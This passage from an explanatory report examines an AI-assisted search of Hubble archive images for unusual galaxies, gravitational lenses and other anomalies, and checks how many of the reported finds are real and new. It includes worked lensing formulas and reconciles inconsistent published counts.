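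According to *The SAMI Galaxy Survey* (2026), visible or near-infrared images may not reveal a galaxy in the early phase of stripping, or one whose tail forms no stars. The 35 jellyfish galaxies are therefore the more conspicuous cases.

O'Ryan and Gómez wrote that samples of jellyfish galaxies rarely exceeded 200, which would have made 18 new ones a respectable contribution. Bellhouse and colleagues have since asked volunteers to classify 49,703 galaxies in and around 79 clusters and groups, and ended up with 6,739 candidates, 6,621 of them new. In a test on one cluster, experts agreed with 63% of the volunteers' candidates, and the volunteers found 57% of the ones experts had picked. If the 63% rate held throughout, experts would accept about 4,200 of the candidates. All of these clusters are fairly close, with redshifts below 0.06, so Hubble's sharper images could still reveal more jellyfish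 galaxies at greater distances.

Larger samples would help show where stripping happens. Bellhouse and colleagues found that the share of galaxies that look stripped rises from about 10% in small groups to 20–30% in massive clusters. Earlier work also found more stripped galaxies in disturbed clusters, but the sample was too small to be sure of the pattern. The Hubble jellyfish can't be used to compare clusters with emptier regions, because O'Ryan labelled galaxies as jellyfish only if they were in clusters.

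### Ring galaxies and collisional rings

Vizgan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) write in *JWST's PEARLS* that about a fifth of spiral galaxies have a ring of some kind. Most rings form without a collision, at distances from the centre where the orbits of stars and gas are in resonance with the rotating spiral arms or bar, so material collects there. O'Ryan used a stricter rule and looked for a large, empty gap in the disc with a ring on the outskirts.

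He found 12 rings, which seems low because published samples contain several hundred. AnomalyMatch may well have given other rings low scores, as it did in the Galaxy Zoo test. If so, the 12 are only the ones that happened to resemble something in the training set.

A collisional ring forms when a small galaxy passes through the middle of a larger disc galaxy. The small galaxy's gravity draws the disc's stars and gas inwards, and once it has gone, they rebound and crowd together in a ring that spreads outwards, a little like a ripple on a pond. The wave compresses gas and sets off a burst of star formation. *GA-NIFS* (2025), a study of a very distant example, estimates the time since the impact by dividing the ring's radius by its expansion speed. A ring with a radius of 15,000 light years, growing at a steady 70 kilometres a second, would be about 64 million years old.

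These rings are rare because the small galaxy has to hit close to the centre and the ring doesn't last long. Vizgan and colleagues estimate that 0.01% of all galaxies have one. At that rate, even a million galaxies would include about a hundred, and O'Ryan found two. Many of the galaxies in the cutouts are too small or faint to show a ring, so the search shouldn't be expected to find a hundred, but it probably missed some.

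To separate collisional rings from ordinary ones, O'Ryan looked for a much brighter ring, often bent or lumpy, in a disturbed disc, and considered whether another galaxy was nearby. He then compared his two candidates with pictures of known examples. ESA/Hubble released an image of one candidate, a mostly red galaxy in the constellation Boötes with a dark hole in the middle, spots of light around the ring and an arm sticking out on one side. NASA compares it to a number nine tipped over to the left.

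Shape alone is fairly weak evidence of a collision. The case in *GA-NIFS* also rests on a companion galaxy, the motion of the gas and signs of a recent burst of star formation. A simpler test is colour, which should change steadily with distance from the centre because the wave leaves older stars behind as it moves outwards. *Integral Field Spectroscopy of Collisional Ring Galaxies I* (2026) describes an earlier study that found this change in at least nine of 15 candidates. The Boötes picture includes data from a blue filter as well as F814W, so the colour test would need no new observations.

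A ring can also be mistaken for a gravitational lens. Vizgan and colleagues studied a small red galaxy surrounded by a blue ring with three bright clumps, which other astronomers had suggested was a lens. They had images in nine filters, compared with O'Ryan's one, and a spectrum showing light from a redshift of about 4. They argue strongly for a collisional ring, partly because the three clumps have different colours, which lensing doesn't easily explain. But they can't entirely exclude a lens, and want a more detailed spectrum that would show how the gas is moving.

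A bigger sample could settle whether collisional rings have become more or less common over time. One calculation cited by Vizgan and colleagues shows their number per unit volume increasing as the universe ages, while simulations and some observations suggest that they form at a roughly constant rate. Astronomers have proposed using the rings to trace how often galaxies merge, though the same simulations suggest that the result would be biased. Expanding rings can also be used to study the strength and shape of an individual galaxy's gravity, according to *The Bullseye* (2025), which describes a galaxy with nine rings. The paper also discusses the possibility that old rings fade into giant, very dim galaxies, whose origin is hard to explain.

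### Clumpy galaxies

Many galaxies from the first half of the universe's history have gas-rich discs with a few huge, bright clumps where stars are forming. These galaxies are most common at redshifts between 1 and 3. A clump looks a lot like the core of a second galaxy, so O’Ryan and Gómez distinguished clumpy galaxies from mergers by checking whether the disc was distorted and counting the bright spots. A merger usually has one extra core, so several extra spots suggest clumps, especially if they sit in spiral arms that a merger would have destroyed.

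The clues help, but a collision can also make a galaxy clumpy. *Massive star clusters and clumps in the collisional ring galaxy Arp 147* (2026) studies a galaxy where an impact set off star formation intense enough to produce clumps all along the ring, and notes that collisions and mergers are known to increase the number of such bright clumps. A recent merger could therefore have several bright clumps and be misclassified.

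Measuring the shape would not remove the problem. Kaviraj gives a standard measure of asymmetry, which compares an image with a copy turned through 180 degrees:

*A* = Σ|*I* − *I*₁₈₀| / Σ|*I*| − *A*_bgr

*I* is the brightness of each pixel, *I*₁₈₀ is the brightness of the same pixel in the turned copy, and *A*_bgr corrects for the background. A row of four pixels with brightness 4, 2, 2 and 0 becomes 0, 2, 2 and 4 when turned. The differences between the two rows add up to 8, and so do the original brightness values, so *A* is 1 before the correction. A perfectly symmetrical galaxy would score 0. Anyone can repeat the measurement, but one bright clump on the edge of a disc raises the score just as a second core would.

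The catalogue contains only 11 clumpy galaxies, so it adds little to existing samples of 100 to 1,000. Clumpy galaxies may matter more as a source of error among the mergers. If 5% of the galaxies O'Ryan classified as mergers were actually clumpy galaxies, the merger class would contain about 31 of them, nearly three times as many as the clumpy class.

### Classes that need more than a picture

The remaining small classes can't be identified from one image alone. A supernova is an exploding star, and in a single image it appears as a bright dot on a galaxy, much like a star in our own galaxy that happens to be in front. O'Ryan recognised two supernova host galaxies because astronomers had already published them. The same is true of the submillimetre galaxy, a dusty type that is brightest at wavelengths just under a millimetre, about a thousand times longer than the wavelengths the F814W filter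 lets through.

An active nucleus is a giant black hole at a galaxy's centre that is pulling in surrounding material. Astronomers normally identify one from its spectrum, but O'Ryan looked for a bright point at the galaxy's centre, which only the most luminous active nuclei show. O'Ryan and Gómez write that seven of the eight active nuclei had an associated publication, but their table lists only four, so it is unclear how many were identified from the bright point alone.

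Some of these black holes fire narrow jets at close to the speed of light. Jets are common in radio and X-ray images but rare in visible light, where known samples number in the tens. Eight new ones would be a useful addition if they are real. O'Ryan learned what to look for from published examples in the catalogue, then labelled others that had a small jet or an object apparently moving away from the core. A single image can't show motion, and a thin companion galaxy or a short tidal tail could look similar, so radio observations would be a good first check.

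"High redshift" is the least certain of these labels. O'Ryan applied it to objects that looked disturbed but were barely brighter than the background. Seven of the 28 had been described in publications, and those were distant, small and clumpy. The other 21 may be too, but small, dim galaxies also exist nearby, and brightness in one filter can't distinguish them from distant ones.

### Odd and unclassified objects

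The 164 "odd" galaxies are the second-largest class, after mergers. O'Ryan used this class for galaxies that were too irregular to call nominal but met none of the other rules. Many are in clusters, and O'Ryan and Gómez suggest that some were distorted by harassment, the cumulative effect of fast, close encounters with other cluster galaxies. Others are simply irregular. O'Ryan and Gómez admit that these galaxies are close to nominal, so the number of anomalies depends a good deal on one person's judgment of what counts as nominal.

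The press releases presented the 43 unclassified objects as more mysterious than the journal article does. O'Ryan and Gómez write that many of them could be jellyfish galaxies because they look stripped, although they aren't in a dense cluster. Others have curved shapes that fit none of the classes. Some may not be galaxies, and O'Ryan and Gómez say they have limited expertise in other kinds of object.

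At least part of the mystery comes from the classification rules. A galaxy with a stripped-looking tail is classed as a jellyfish if it has a bow shock and is in a cluster. It may be classed as "odd" if it has no bow shock, or left unclassified if it is outside a cluster. Bellhouse and colleagues cite 70% contamination for candidates outside clusters, so most of the stripped-looking objects among the 43 probably have another explanation, such as a merger with no visible partner. All 43 are unreferenced, which isn't surprising, because O'Ryan could often have identified an object from a publication about it.

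ESA/Hubble released a picture of one of them, in Cetus. At its centre is a small disc with blotches of light. Two arcs leave the top of the disc, one curving left and the other right, and rejoin it at the bottom, forming an open loop on each side. A caption in O'Ryan and Gómez's CERN Courier article likens it to the Starship Enterprise. ESA/Hubble calls it a two-sided galaxy of uncertain type, while NASA describes it as a face-on spiral with faint, broad arcs to its left and right.

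O'Ryan and Gómez added images of the 43 objects to their public data in July 2025, after comments from the journal's referee, and invited other astronomers to work on them. In March 2026 they wrote in CERN Courier that the objects were still unknown. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an identification or follow-up observation of any of them. A spectrum of the Cetus object's core and loops would at least show whether they are at the same distance. *High-Redshift Gravitational Lens Discoveries in JWST NIRCam Using AnomalyMatch* (2026) later used the same program to search JWST images for gravitational lenses.

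## Gravitational lenses, arcs and lensed quasars

O'Ryan attributed 184 of the 1,339 entries to gravitational lensing. He sorted them by the size of the foreground mass and the kind of object behind it.

| Kind | Foreground mass | Background object | Found | Unreferenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy-scale lens | One galaxy | Galaxy | 140 | 86 |
| Cluster arc | Cluster of galaxies | Galaxy | 39 | 20 |
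| Lensed quasar | One galaxy | Quasar | 5 | 0 |

O’Ryan and Gómez made no lens models and took no new observations, so all 106 unreferenced entries are candidates. (Their introduction lists "138 candidate gravitational lenses" among the new finds, but their table supports only 86, or 106 with the cluster arcs.)

### How a galaxy bends light

Light bends slightly when it passes near a massive object. If a distant galaxy lies almost directly behind a nearer one, its light can reach us around both sides, and we see it more than once, usually stretched into arcs. Perfect alignment produces a full circle, called an Einstein ring. Fewer than 0.1% of observed galaxies are aligned closely enough, as Lines, Holloway and colleagues (2026) write in *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) A*, a catalogue of lens candidates from the Euclid space telescope.

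The simplest useful model of a lens is the singular isothermal sphere, a round mass whose density falls with the square of the distance from its centre. According to *Cluster Lenses* (2012), it reproduces the way stars orbit in disc galaxies and also appears to suit clusters. In this model, light bends by the same angle however far from the centre it passes. The angular radius of the ring, known as the Einstein radius, is

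θ = 4π(σ/c)² · D_ls/D_s

Here σ is the velocity dispersion, the spread in the speeds of the galaxy's stars along our line of sight, and c is the speed of light. D_s is the distance from us to the background source, and D_ls is the distance from the lens to the source. The ratio D_ls/D_s is close to 0 if the source is just behind the lens, and approaches 1 if the source is much farther than the lens.

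A massive galaxy might have σ = 250 km/s, which makes 4π(σ/c)² equal to 8.74 × 10⁻⁶ radians, or 1.8 arcseconds. With a distance ratio of 0.6, θ is about 1.1 arcseconds. Hubble cutouts have 20 pixels to the arcsecond, so the ring's radius is about 22 pixels and the whole ring fits easily in the 150-pixel-wide frame. Many lenses are smaller. The typical radius in the Euclid catalogue is 0.85 arcseconds, and Lines and colleagues cite a theoretical average of 0.4 arcseconds, which would be eight pixels in a Hubble cutout.

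Sources are rarely exactly behind the lens. If the source is off-centre by a small angle β, the model gives one image at θ + β from the centre and another on the opposite side at θ − β. *First Steps Toward a Method for Estimating Cosmological Parameters using Strong Lensing* (2017) gives their magnifications as 1 + θ/β and 1 − θ/β, where a negative value means the image is mirror-reversed. With θ = 1.1 and β = 0.2 arcseconds, the images are 1.3 and 0.9 arcseconds from the centre, magnified 6.5 and 4.5 times. Together they make the source look 11 times as bright. If β is larger than θ, there is only one image, and the system is not a strong lens.

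### Weighing galaxies and testing cosmology

Lensing depends on all the matter in the foreground galaxy, including dark matter, which gives off no light. Lines and colleagues call it one of the most robust ways to measure a galaxy's total mass. In the simple model, the mass inside a ring of physical radius *R* is

*M* = πσ²*R*/*G*

where *G* is the gravitational constant. If the galaxy in the example is at a redshift of 0.5, its ring has a radius of about 22,000 light years and encloses about 300 billion times the mass of the Sun. In practice, astronomers work in the other direction. They measure the ring and the two redshifts, which give the distances, and calculate the mass from those. Comparing the result with the galaxy's starlight shows how much of the mass is dark.

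Lenses are useful for cosmology because the distance ratio depends on how the universe has expanded, but the effect on a single ring is small. *Constraints on Cosmological Parameters from Strong Gravitational Lensing by Galaxy Clusters* (2012) considers a cluster with σ = 1,000 km/s and finds that different assumptions about dark energy change a radius of up to 25 arcseconds by less than 1 arcsecond. A 2% error in σ would change the radius by about the same amount. If the cluster lenses two sources at different distances, σ cancels out of the ratio of their Einstein radii. The cancellation is exact only in the simple model, since real clusters are lumpier.

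Lensed quasars can also be used to measure the Hubble constant, the present expansion rate of the universe. A quasar's brightness varies, and because light takes longer to reach us along some paths than others, each change appears in some images before others. For a given lens, these delays are inversely proportional to the Hubble constant. Calculating the constant from a measured delay requires a good model of the lens's mass.

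### Arcs too large for the frame

For a cluster with σ = 1,000 km/s and the same distance ratio of 0.6, the Einstein radius is about 17 arcseconds. *Cosmological Applications of Gravitational Lensing* gives a similar figure, 16 arcseconds, for a cluster at redshift 0.3 and a source at redshift 1. The Hubble cutouts extend only 3.75 arcseconds from centre to edge, so a full ring around a typical massive cluster would be far too large to fit. At this distance ratio, a full ring around a centred lens would fit only if σ were below about 465 km/s.

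AnomalyMatch therefore scored pieces of cluster arcs. If an arc has a radius of 17 arcseconds, a piece that crosses the whole frame bows by only about eight pixels, so it would look almost straight, much like a thin galaxy seen edge-on. O'Ryan could see the full arcs in ESASky. This makes the identification more convincing, because an arc that curves around the middle of a cluster is much less likely to be an ordinary galaxy than an isolated streak is.

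### What looks like a lens in one filter

O'Ryan and Gómez expect spiral arms to be the main source of false lenses. In a greyscale cutout, a lensed arc is a thin, curved streak beside a brighter galaxy. A spiral arm can look the same if its inner end fades into the galaxy's glow. Ring galaxies and tidal tails can also be mistaken for lenses. An arc's brightness sometimes sets it apart from the galaxy.

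Shape can also help distinguish a lensed arc from a spiral arm. A lensed arc curves around the mass that bends the light, while a spiral arm winds outwards. A lens should also have a second image on the far side of the galaxy. In the worked example, that image is fainter and lies closer to the centre, where the galaxy's own light can hide it. Many spirals also have an arm on the far side, so a feature there isn't enough to confirm a lens.

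Gravity bends light of every wavelength by the same angle, so two images of one source should have matching colours, usually different from the foreground galaxy's. In *High-Redshift Gravitational Lens Discoveries in JWST NIRCam Using AnomalyMatch*, a later search, four experts graded candidates from pictures made with four filters. Grade A required a clear arc of a distinct colour, typically with a second image. Many grade C candidates had a companion nearby and an arc the same colour as the main galaxy, which suggests a merger.

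Colour can mislead as well. One candidate in that search received only a B because its arc was the same colour as the foreground galaxy, although the paper confidently identifies it as a lens from its geometry. A spiral galaxy can also be mistaken for a lens, because arms full of young stars are often bluer than the galaxy's older centre, and many real lenses show the same contrast.

### What confirmation takes

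Confirming a lens definitively usually requires two redshifts, one for the foreground galaxy and a higher one for the arc. The difference rules out a spiral arm or tidal tail, which would have the same redshift as its galaxy. *DESI Strong Lens Foundry II* (2025) compares three systems that each showed a faint blue arc beside a red galaxy. Spectra showed that only one was a lens, though experts had given a grade of B to both the lens and one of the other two systems.

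Two redshifts are not always enough to confirm a lens, because the background galaxy can lie outside the Einstein radius, where it has only one image. *The DESI Single Fiber Lens Search. I* (2025) searched the spectra of 5.8 million red galaxies for light from a more distant galaxy. It lists 4,110 candidates but estimates that only 53% are true lenses, and sharp images are still needed to identify them.

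A lens model can help settle such cases. The modeller chooses a mass distribution for the foreground galaxy and a shape for the source, calculates the resulting image, and adjusts both until the calculated image matches the observed one. Subtracting the foreground galaxy's light may also reveal a hidden second image. Lines and colleagues describe automated models of their "sure" (grade A) and "probable" (grade B) candidates, which at least four experts checked. The experts agreed that the model had worked for 67% of grade A systems and 43% of grade B. At least half of them doubted that the system was a lens in only 0.4% of grade A cases and 4.8% of grade B. A successful model supports a lens interpretation but does not prove it, and many failures came from the software.

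The number of candidates astronomers confirm depends largely on how they get the spectra. *DESI Strong Lens Foundry IV* (2025) reports individual observations with the Very Large Telescope in Chile. *Confirming HSC strong lens candidates with DESI Spectroscopy. I* (Shu and Li, 2025) checks candidates against existing spectra from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which surveys millions of galaxies. *Gravitational Lenses in UNIONS and Euclid (GLUE) I* (2025) uses survey spectra and some new observations.

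| Search | Candidates | Spectroscopic results |
|---|---|---|
| *DESI Strong Lens Foundry IV* | 76 | Both redshifts for 55; 6 not lenses |
| Shu and Li | About 500 | Both redshifts for 27 |
| *Gravitational Lenses in UNIONS and Euclid (GLUE) I* | 1,346 | Both redshifts for 15 in survey spectra; 7 sources confirmed by new observations |

The rates run from 72% in the first row to less than 2% in the last, but the low figures mostly reflect missing data. In the last search, 580 candidates had a redshift for the foreground galaxy, but very few of the survey spectra showed the fainter source. The 76 systems in the first row are a better guide to how often a good candidate is real. Of the 61 with a clear result, 90% were lenses. But teams tend to use large telescopes on their more promising candidates, so an unselected list would probably contain a smaller share of lenses.

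A top grade doesn't guarantee that a candidate is a lens. Lines and colleagues describe new spectra of 12 Euclid candidates, including one graded A that seems not to be a lens. Its arc showed emission at the same redshift as the galaxy in front, although the atmosphere may have blurred the galaxy's light into the arc's spectrum.

### The 86 new candidates since publication

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a lens model or a source redshift for any of the 86 unreferenced lenses. *High-Redshift Gravitational Lens Discoveries in JWST NIRCam Using AnomalyMatch* repeats the figure of 86 but reports no follow-up of the lenses.

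One of the 54 previously known lenses is almost certainly also in the JWST list, as a grade A lens. Its position in the sample rows printed in the Hubble article is within an arcsecond of the JWST position. (The JWST table seems to mark it as new, but the entries in that column appear to be reversed, since they match the paper's totals only if "false" means new.) This agreement is encouraging but is weak evidence about the other 86, because astronomers had already identified this one as a lens.

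The 86 candidates also have no grades, so confirmation rates from other searches are hard to apply to them. In the JWST search, 18 of the 37 new candidates were grade C. *Euclid* (2025), a search of that telescope's early images, warns that most grade C candidates are unlikely to be lenses. If several experts graded the 86 Hubble cutouts, observers would know which candidates to follow up first. The positions are public, so anyone could also check them against DESI's spectra, as Shu and Li did with their candidates.

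### Lensed quasars as a test of unseen types

O'Ryan and Gómez say that fewer than 200 lensed quasars are known. The points of light often form a cross around the foreground galaxy. This shape alone is poor evidence of a lensed quasar because very compact galaxies can produce the same pattern, and Lines and colleagues write that point-like arrangements are false alarms much more often than arcs are. The five lensed quasars in the Hubble catalogue are more certain because all of them were already in the literature. O'Ryan and Gómez had expected this, since Hubble observations of such rare objects are mostly deliberate.

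The five lensed quasars are more interesting as a test of whether AnomalyMatch can find a type of object nobody has labelled. AnomalyMatch gave the first one a high score before O'Ryan and Gómez had labelled any lensed quasars.

In the preprint, O'Ryan and Gómez wrote that AnomalyMatch "excelled" at finding anomalies it had no examples of. In the published article, they more cautiously suggested that lensed quasars share features with types the network had trained on, such as the arcs of gravitational lenses and the multiple bright regions of mergers. They also added a concession that the network would probably miss fundamentally different shapes.

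The explanation is plausible, but O'Ryan and Gómez do not say whether they had labelled any lenses or mergers by the time the first quasar appeared. If they had not, the network may have relied on the three original protoplanetary disks, whose two bright patches look a little like two images of a quasar on either side of a faint galaxy.

The test is also very small. Only the first quasar clearly counts as a find from an unseen type, because the network had trained on an example before it found the other four. O'Ryan and Gómez also learned about an unseen type only when its objects scored highly, and the low scores for ring galaxies in the Galaxy Zoo test suggest that AnomalyMatch can miss a type it has not trained on.

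Gómez and colleagues claim more broadly that AnomalyMatch generalises well beyond its original target, because a search that started with three disks eventually found 17 categories of anomaly. (The Hubble article gives 19 categories, but its table supports 17.) The claim is fair for the program and its user working together, but the search doesn't show what the network can do alone, because O'Ryan and Gómez kept adding new types to the labelled set as they found them.

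O'Ryan and Gómez could run a stronger test with the existing data by removing all 63 gravitational lenses, the cluster arcs and the lensed quasars from the labelled set, retraining the network, and counting how many of the 54 known lenses still rank in the top 5,000. Repeating this with mergers or jellyfish galaxies would show how different an object can be from the labelled examples before the network misses it.

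## How many of the finds are real, and how many are new

ESA/Hubble announced that more than 1,300 of the inspected sources were true anomalies and more than 800 of these had never appeared in the scientific literature. The figures in the journal article support a count of about 1,176 anomalies, roughly 750 of them unreferenced. Most of the difference comes from the 163 entries that O'Ryan classed as nominal.

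### Reconciling the counts

| Source of the count | Objects | Unreferenced | Share unreferenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal article, whole list | 1,339 | 811 | 61% |
| Sum of the article's class table | 1,336 | 852 | 64% |
| Same table without nominal entries | 1,173 | 749 | 64% |
| Article and data release, anomalies only | 1,176 | not stated | not stated |
| ESA/Hubble, "true anomalies" | more than 1,300 | more than 800 | not stated |

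Subtracting the 163 nominal entries from 1,339 leaves 1,176 objects. O'Ryan and Gómez call these "newly found anomalies", but according to their own table, 424 of them already had a publication.

The class table is three objects short of 1,339. The missing three are probably two jellyfish galaxies and a globular cluster (a dense ball of stars), since O'Ryan and Gómez's data release lists 37 jellyfish galaxies to the table's 35, and a globular cluster that the table leaves out. Adding the globular cluster and the nominal class would also bring the table's 17 kinds of anomaly up to the 19 given in the article.

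The data release also contains errors. Its class counts add up to only 1,054, mainly because it lists 43 odd galaxies instead of 164. There are also 43 unclassified objects, so someone may have copied the wrong number. Correcting this brings the total to 1,175, and adding a second supernova host, which is in the article but not in the data release, would make it 1,176.

The gap between 811 and 852 unreferenced objects is harder to explain. Leaving out the 43 unclassified objects would reduce 852 to 809, and two of the three missing objects could make up the rest, but there is no obvious reason to exclude the unclassified ones. Alternatively, O'Ryan and Gómez may have used "referenced" in two ways. In the article's notes on the catalogue, it means that they used the literature to classify the object. In the data release, it means that the object had appeared in the literature at all. This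 broader meaning would leave fewer objects unreferenced. But the table counts 60 galaxies in the "odd" group as referenced, even though O'Ryan and Gómez write that no literature helped them classify this group. The catalogue file gives a status for every object, so counting the unreferenced rows should show which total is right.

The "about 65%" in the article doesn't match 811 either, since 811 is 61% of 1,339 and 69% of 1,176. It may be the table's 64%, rounded. CERN Courier repeats both the 811 and the 65%, and describes all 1,339 entries as anomalies.

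If the table is right, there are 749 unreferenced anomalies, or 752 if the three missing objects are also unreferenced. The "more than 800" in the press releases then includes around 60 objects that O'Ryan had judged ordinary. The ESA/Hubble image caption *Astrophysical anomalies from Hubble's archive* (2026) goes further, stating that the team "confirmed almost 1400 anomalies", although O'Ryan and Gómez ask users to treat the unreferenced ones as candidates. NASA described them more cautiously as "more than 1,300 objects with an odd appearance".

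### The false alarms

The 163 nominal entries are 12% of the list, which O'Ryan and Gómez round to about 10%. Most are very small sources that might be merging but show too little detail to tell. Others are image faults that lined up by chance with a star or another point of light. The rest include star fields, often from a Hubble survey of the Andromeda galaxy or from studies of large globular clusters. O'Ryan and Gómez note that many of these images are unusual for the archive, but not in a way that is useful to astronomers.

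Star fields did not fill the top of the ranking, though they easily could have. If the nominal entries had as many duplicates as the others, about 600 of the top 5,000 cutouts were nominal, or about six in every million nominal cutouts in the archive. That rate is very low, but O'Ryan and Gómez achieved it by accepting only the top 0.005% of the ranking.

The 12% false-alarm rate depends on where O'Ryan drew the line between odd and nominal. Some of the tiny sources may be real mergers, which would lower the rate. But O'Ryan and Gómez describe the 164 odd galaxies as close to nominal, and a stricter classifier who rejected all of them would get a rate of 24%. The training examples may also lower the rate. If all 375 labelled anomalies are in the list, removing them leaves 801 anomalies and 163 false alarms, a rate of 17%.

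O'Ryan and Gómez decided what counted as an anomaly during training, and O'Ryan then judged the results. The 88% he accepted therefore partly measures how well AnomalyMatch had learned their idea of an anomaly, and another astronomer might have accepted fewer.

The 12% also excludes objects put in the wrong class. If O'Ryan mistook a spiral arm for a lensed arc, for example, the galaxy still counts as a successful find. O'Ryan and Gómez do not estimate how often such mistakes occurred.

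### Classification by one person

The journal article names O'Ryan as the expert classifier. ESA/Hubble wrote that O'Ryan and Gómez "personally inspected" the highest-rated sources, and according to Astrobites, both looked at all 1,339. These accounts could all be true if both men looked at the images and O'Ryan assigned the classes. But O'Ryan and Gómez do not report that two people classified the same objects independently, so there is no measure of how often two classifiers would have agreed.

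Experts can disagree a great deal about which sources deserve a second look. In *Euclid*, the search of early Euclid images, 20 experts completed a first round of selection. Nineteen of them picked 106 sources each on average, with a standard deviation of 100. The other expert picked around 1,600, which is 15 standard deviations above that average. The organisers removed that expert's votes, which halved the number of sources picked by only one expert.

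They could do this because they had 19 other people to compare with. Nobody can tell whether a person classifying alone is typical. Seventeen experts completed the second round, and this time the organisers kept everyone's votes, although the paper reports that some experts still seemed confused about what counts as a lens when the features aren't obvious.

The size of the disagreement in the Euclid search doesn't carry over directly to the Hubble catalogue, because lenses are only one of the catalogue's classes and the first Euclid round was meant to be generous. But faint or ambiguous features are probably hard to judge in the Hubble catalogue too, and many of its classes depend on them. For example, different captions describe the object in Pictor as a merger, a chance alignment and a lens.

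In the later JWST search, *High-Redshift Gravitational Lens Discoveries in JWST NIRCam Using AnomalyMatch*, four experts gave 26 of the 58 candidates only a C, meaning "possible". The Hubble catalogue has no grades, so its users can't tell which lenses O'Ryan was sure about.

According to the version history of the data release, O'Ryan and Gómez revised their list of Hubble lens candidates at least once before they submitted the article, after feedback from other astronomers. They don't say how many objects changed, but the figure of 138 new lenses in the article's introduction may be left over from an earlier count.

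A second astronomer could check the classifications by classifying 200 randomly chosen entries, which would take less than seven hours at two minutes each. That would measure the rate of agreement to within five or six percentage points if the rate is 80% or more. Another test could use the 424 anomalies that have publications. O'Ryan consulted those publications when he classified the objects, but somebody who hadn't read them could classify the objects from the images alone and then compare the answers. The result would probably be slightly better than for the full set of anomalies, because objects that astronomers have already written about tend to be brighter and easier to recognise.

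### What "unreferenced" means

To find out which objects were new, O'Ryan and Gómez used SIMBAD, a database that links astronomical objects to the papers that mention them. They checked whether any source within 3 arcseconds of each object's position had an associated publication, then followed up in ESASky. An object is unreferenced if they found no publication for it.

This is a weaker claim than NASA's, which was that hundreds of the objects had "never been seen before". All of them already had entries in the Hubble Source Catalogue. Astronomers may also have noticed some of them without publishing anything about them. O'Ryan and Gómez accept that some may even have been the reason for the observation.

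A search radius of 3 arcseconds can make a known object look new. Shredding sometimes centres a cutout on a bright clump or a tail, which in a large galaxy can be more than 3 arcseconds from the published position. O'Ryan and Gómez merged cutouts up to 10 arcseconds apart, so the position they kept may not be the closest to the published one. Known cluster arcs are especially likely to look new, because a paper may give the position of the cluster's centre, and a typical arc is much farther from it than 3 arcseconds. The follow-up in ESASky must have caught some of these cases, because O'Ryan and Gómez write that when they widened the view for mergers too large for the cutout, they found both the whole system and the papers about it.

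The check can also make a new find look already known. It accepts any publication, so a galaxy would count as referenced even if it appeared only as one row in a long table of redshifts. The article's table lists five galaxies with jets as referenced, but O'Ryan and Gómez write that the literature reports active jets in only two of them. The other three may be newly identified as jet galaxies. In a crowded field, the publication might be about a different object within 3 arcseconds.

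It is unclear how many of the mergers are new. O'Ryan and Gómez do not say whether SIMBAD included the 2023 merger catalogue, which came from nearly the same cutouts, and they do not report checking their mergers against it.

If SIMBAD did include O'Ryan's 2023 catalogue, the 417 unreferenced mergers are mostly ones that the 2023 search missed or rejected. If it didn't, many of them could be in that catalogue. That seems quite possible, because a network trained specifically on mergers had already scored these images, and mergers that stand out enough to reach AnomalyMatch's top 5,000 should have been among the easier ones to find. If all 417 were already listed, the number of new anomalies would drop from 749 to 332. Both catalogues are public, so anyone could check this by matching sky positions.

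### Why there is no recall figure

O'Ryan could estimate precision because he had looked at everything on the list. To estimate recall, he would also have needed a count of the missed anomalies, and he and Gómez did not look for any among the rest of the 99.6 million cutouts. At 3.7 cutouts per entry, the 1,176 anomalies account for about 4,400 of the top 5,000 cutouts. Recall depends heavily on how common anomalies are, which nobody knows, so the table shows it for three possible rates.

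| Share of cutouts that show an anomaly | Anomalous cutouts in the archive | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | about 5,000 | 88% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 10,000 | 44% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 100,000 | 4% |

The published results are compatible with all three. They rule out only rates below about 1 in 23,000, because the search found more anomalies than such rates would produce.

Recall was probably low, at least for mergers. O'Ryan and colleagues listed 21,926 interacting galaxies in the 2023 catalogue, and the AnomalyMatch list has 629, or about 3% as many. The ranking may not be the cause. After O'Ryan and Gómez removed the duplicates, the top 5,000 cutouts contained only 1,339 objects of any kind, so even a perfect ranking would have left out most of the mergers.

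The low false-alarm rate also suggests that the search stopped with many anomalies left to find. Precision usually falls towards the bottom of a ranked list. If it fell steadily from 100% and averaged 88%, it would have been 76% at the last entry, and most of the next few hundred entries would have been anomalies too. O'Ryan and Gómez do not report how precision changed down the list, though they could calculate this from O'Ryan's classifications and the scores.

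Measuring recall with a random sample, as the UNIONS team did, would be slow. If one cutout in 10,000 shows an anomaly, somebody would have to inspect a million cutouts to find about a hundred, which would take 278 hours at one second each. Sampling more heavily from the high-scoring cutouts would reduce the work, as long as the calculation corrected for the uneven sampling.

A method that takes less work would be to start from published lists of lenses, jellyfish galaxies and rings, pick out the objects that appear in the cutouts but not in the labelled training images, and count how many reached the top 5,000. This would measure recall only for known objects, which are probably easier to find than the rest, so the result is best treated as an upper limit.

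### How surprising the new finds are

O'Ryan and Gómez argue that the number of unreferenced objects is impressive because they found them in the Hubble archive. Astronomers request each Hubble exposure for a particular target, so somebody has usually studied the image closely for at least one purpose. In the press release, Gómez called it a great result to find so many anomalies "where you might expect many to have already been found". The article treats the 65% as evidence that AnomalyMatch would do well on images from survey telescopes, most of which no one looks at.

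The argument is strongest for the gravitational lenses. Many teams look for these, and the images had been public for years, yet 86 of the 140 galaxy-scale candidates still had no references in the literature. If most of them are real, that would be a substantial find for a search that began with three protoplanetary disks.

The overall percentage is much weaker evidence. Of the 163 nominal entries, 103 (63%) were unreferenced, compared with 64% of the anomalies. False alarms were therefore about as likely as real anomalies to have a publication, which suggests the percentage mostly reflects how few sources in Hubble's images anyone has written about. The nominal entries are a small and unusual group, so a comparison with randomly chosen galaxies of similar brightness would be better.

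The share of new finds also varies with how much astronomers value the object. All five lensed quasars were already in the literature, and O'Ryan and Gómez note that finding a new one often leads to a paper. Two thirds of the mergers were unreferenced. Mergers are fairly common, and an astronomer who notices one behind the intended target has little reason to write about it.

Outside astronomers have published little comment on the catalogue. Anavi Uppal, a doctoral student at the University of California, Santa Cruz, wrote in Astrobites that the share of unreferenced objects was exciting, but cautioned that the classifications are not definitive and need follow-up observations. Scientific American quoted only Gómez, from the press release. As of December 2026, no independent team appears to have published a check of the classifications or of how many objects are new.

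## Other searches of Hubble images

Other astronomers have used different methods to search Hubble images for mergers, gravitational lenses and unusual objects. Their results help show how new the AnomalyMatch search was and how much it missed.

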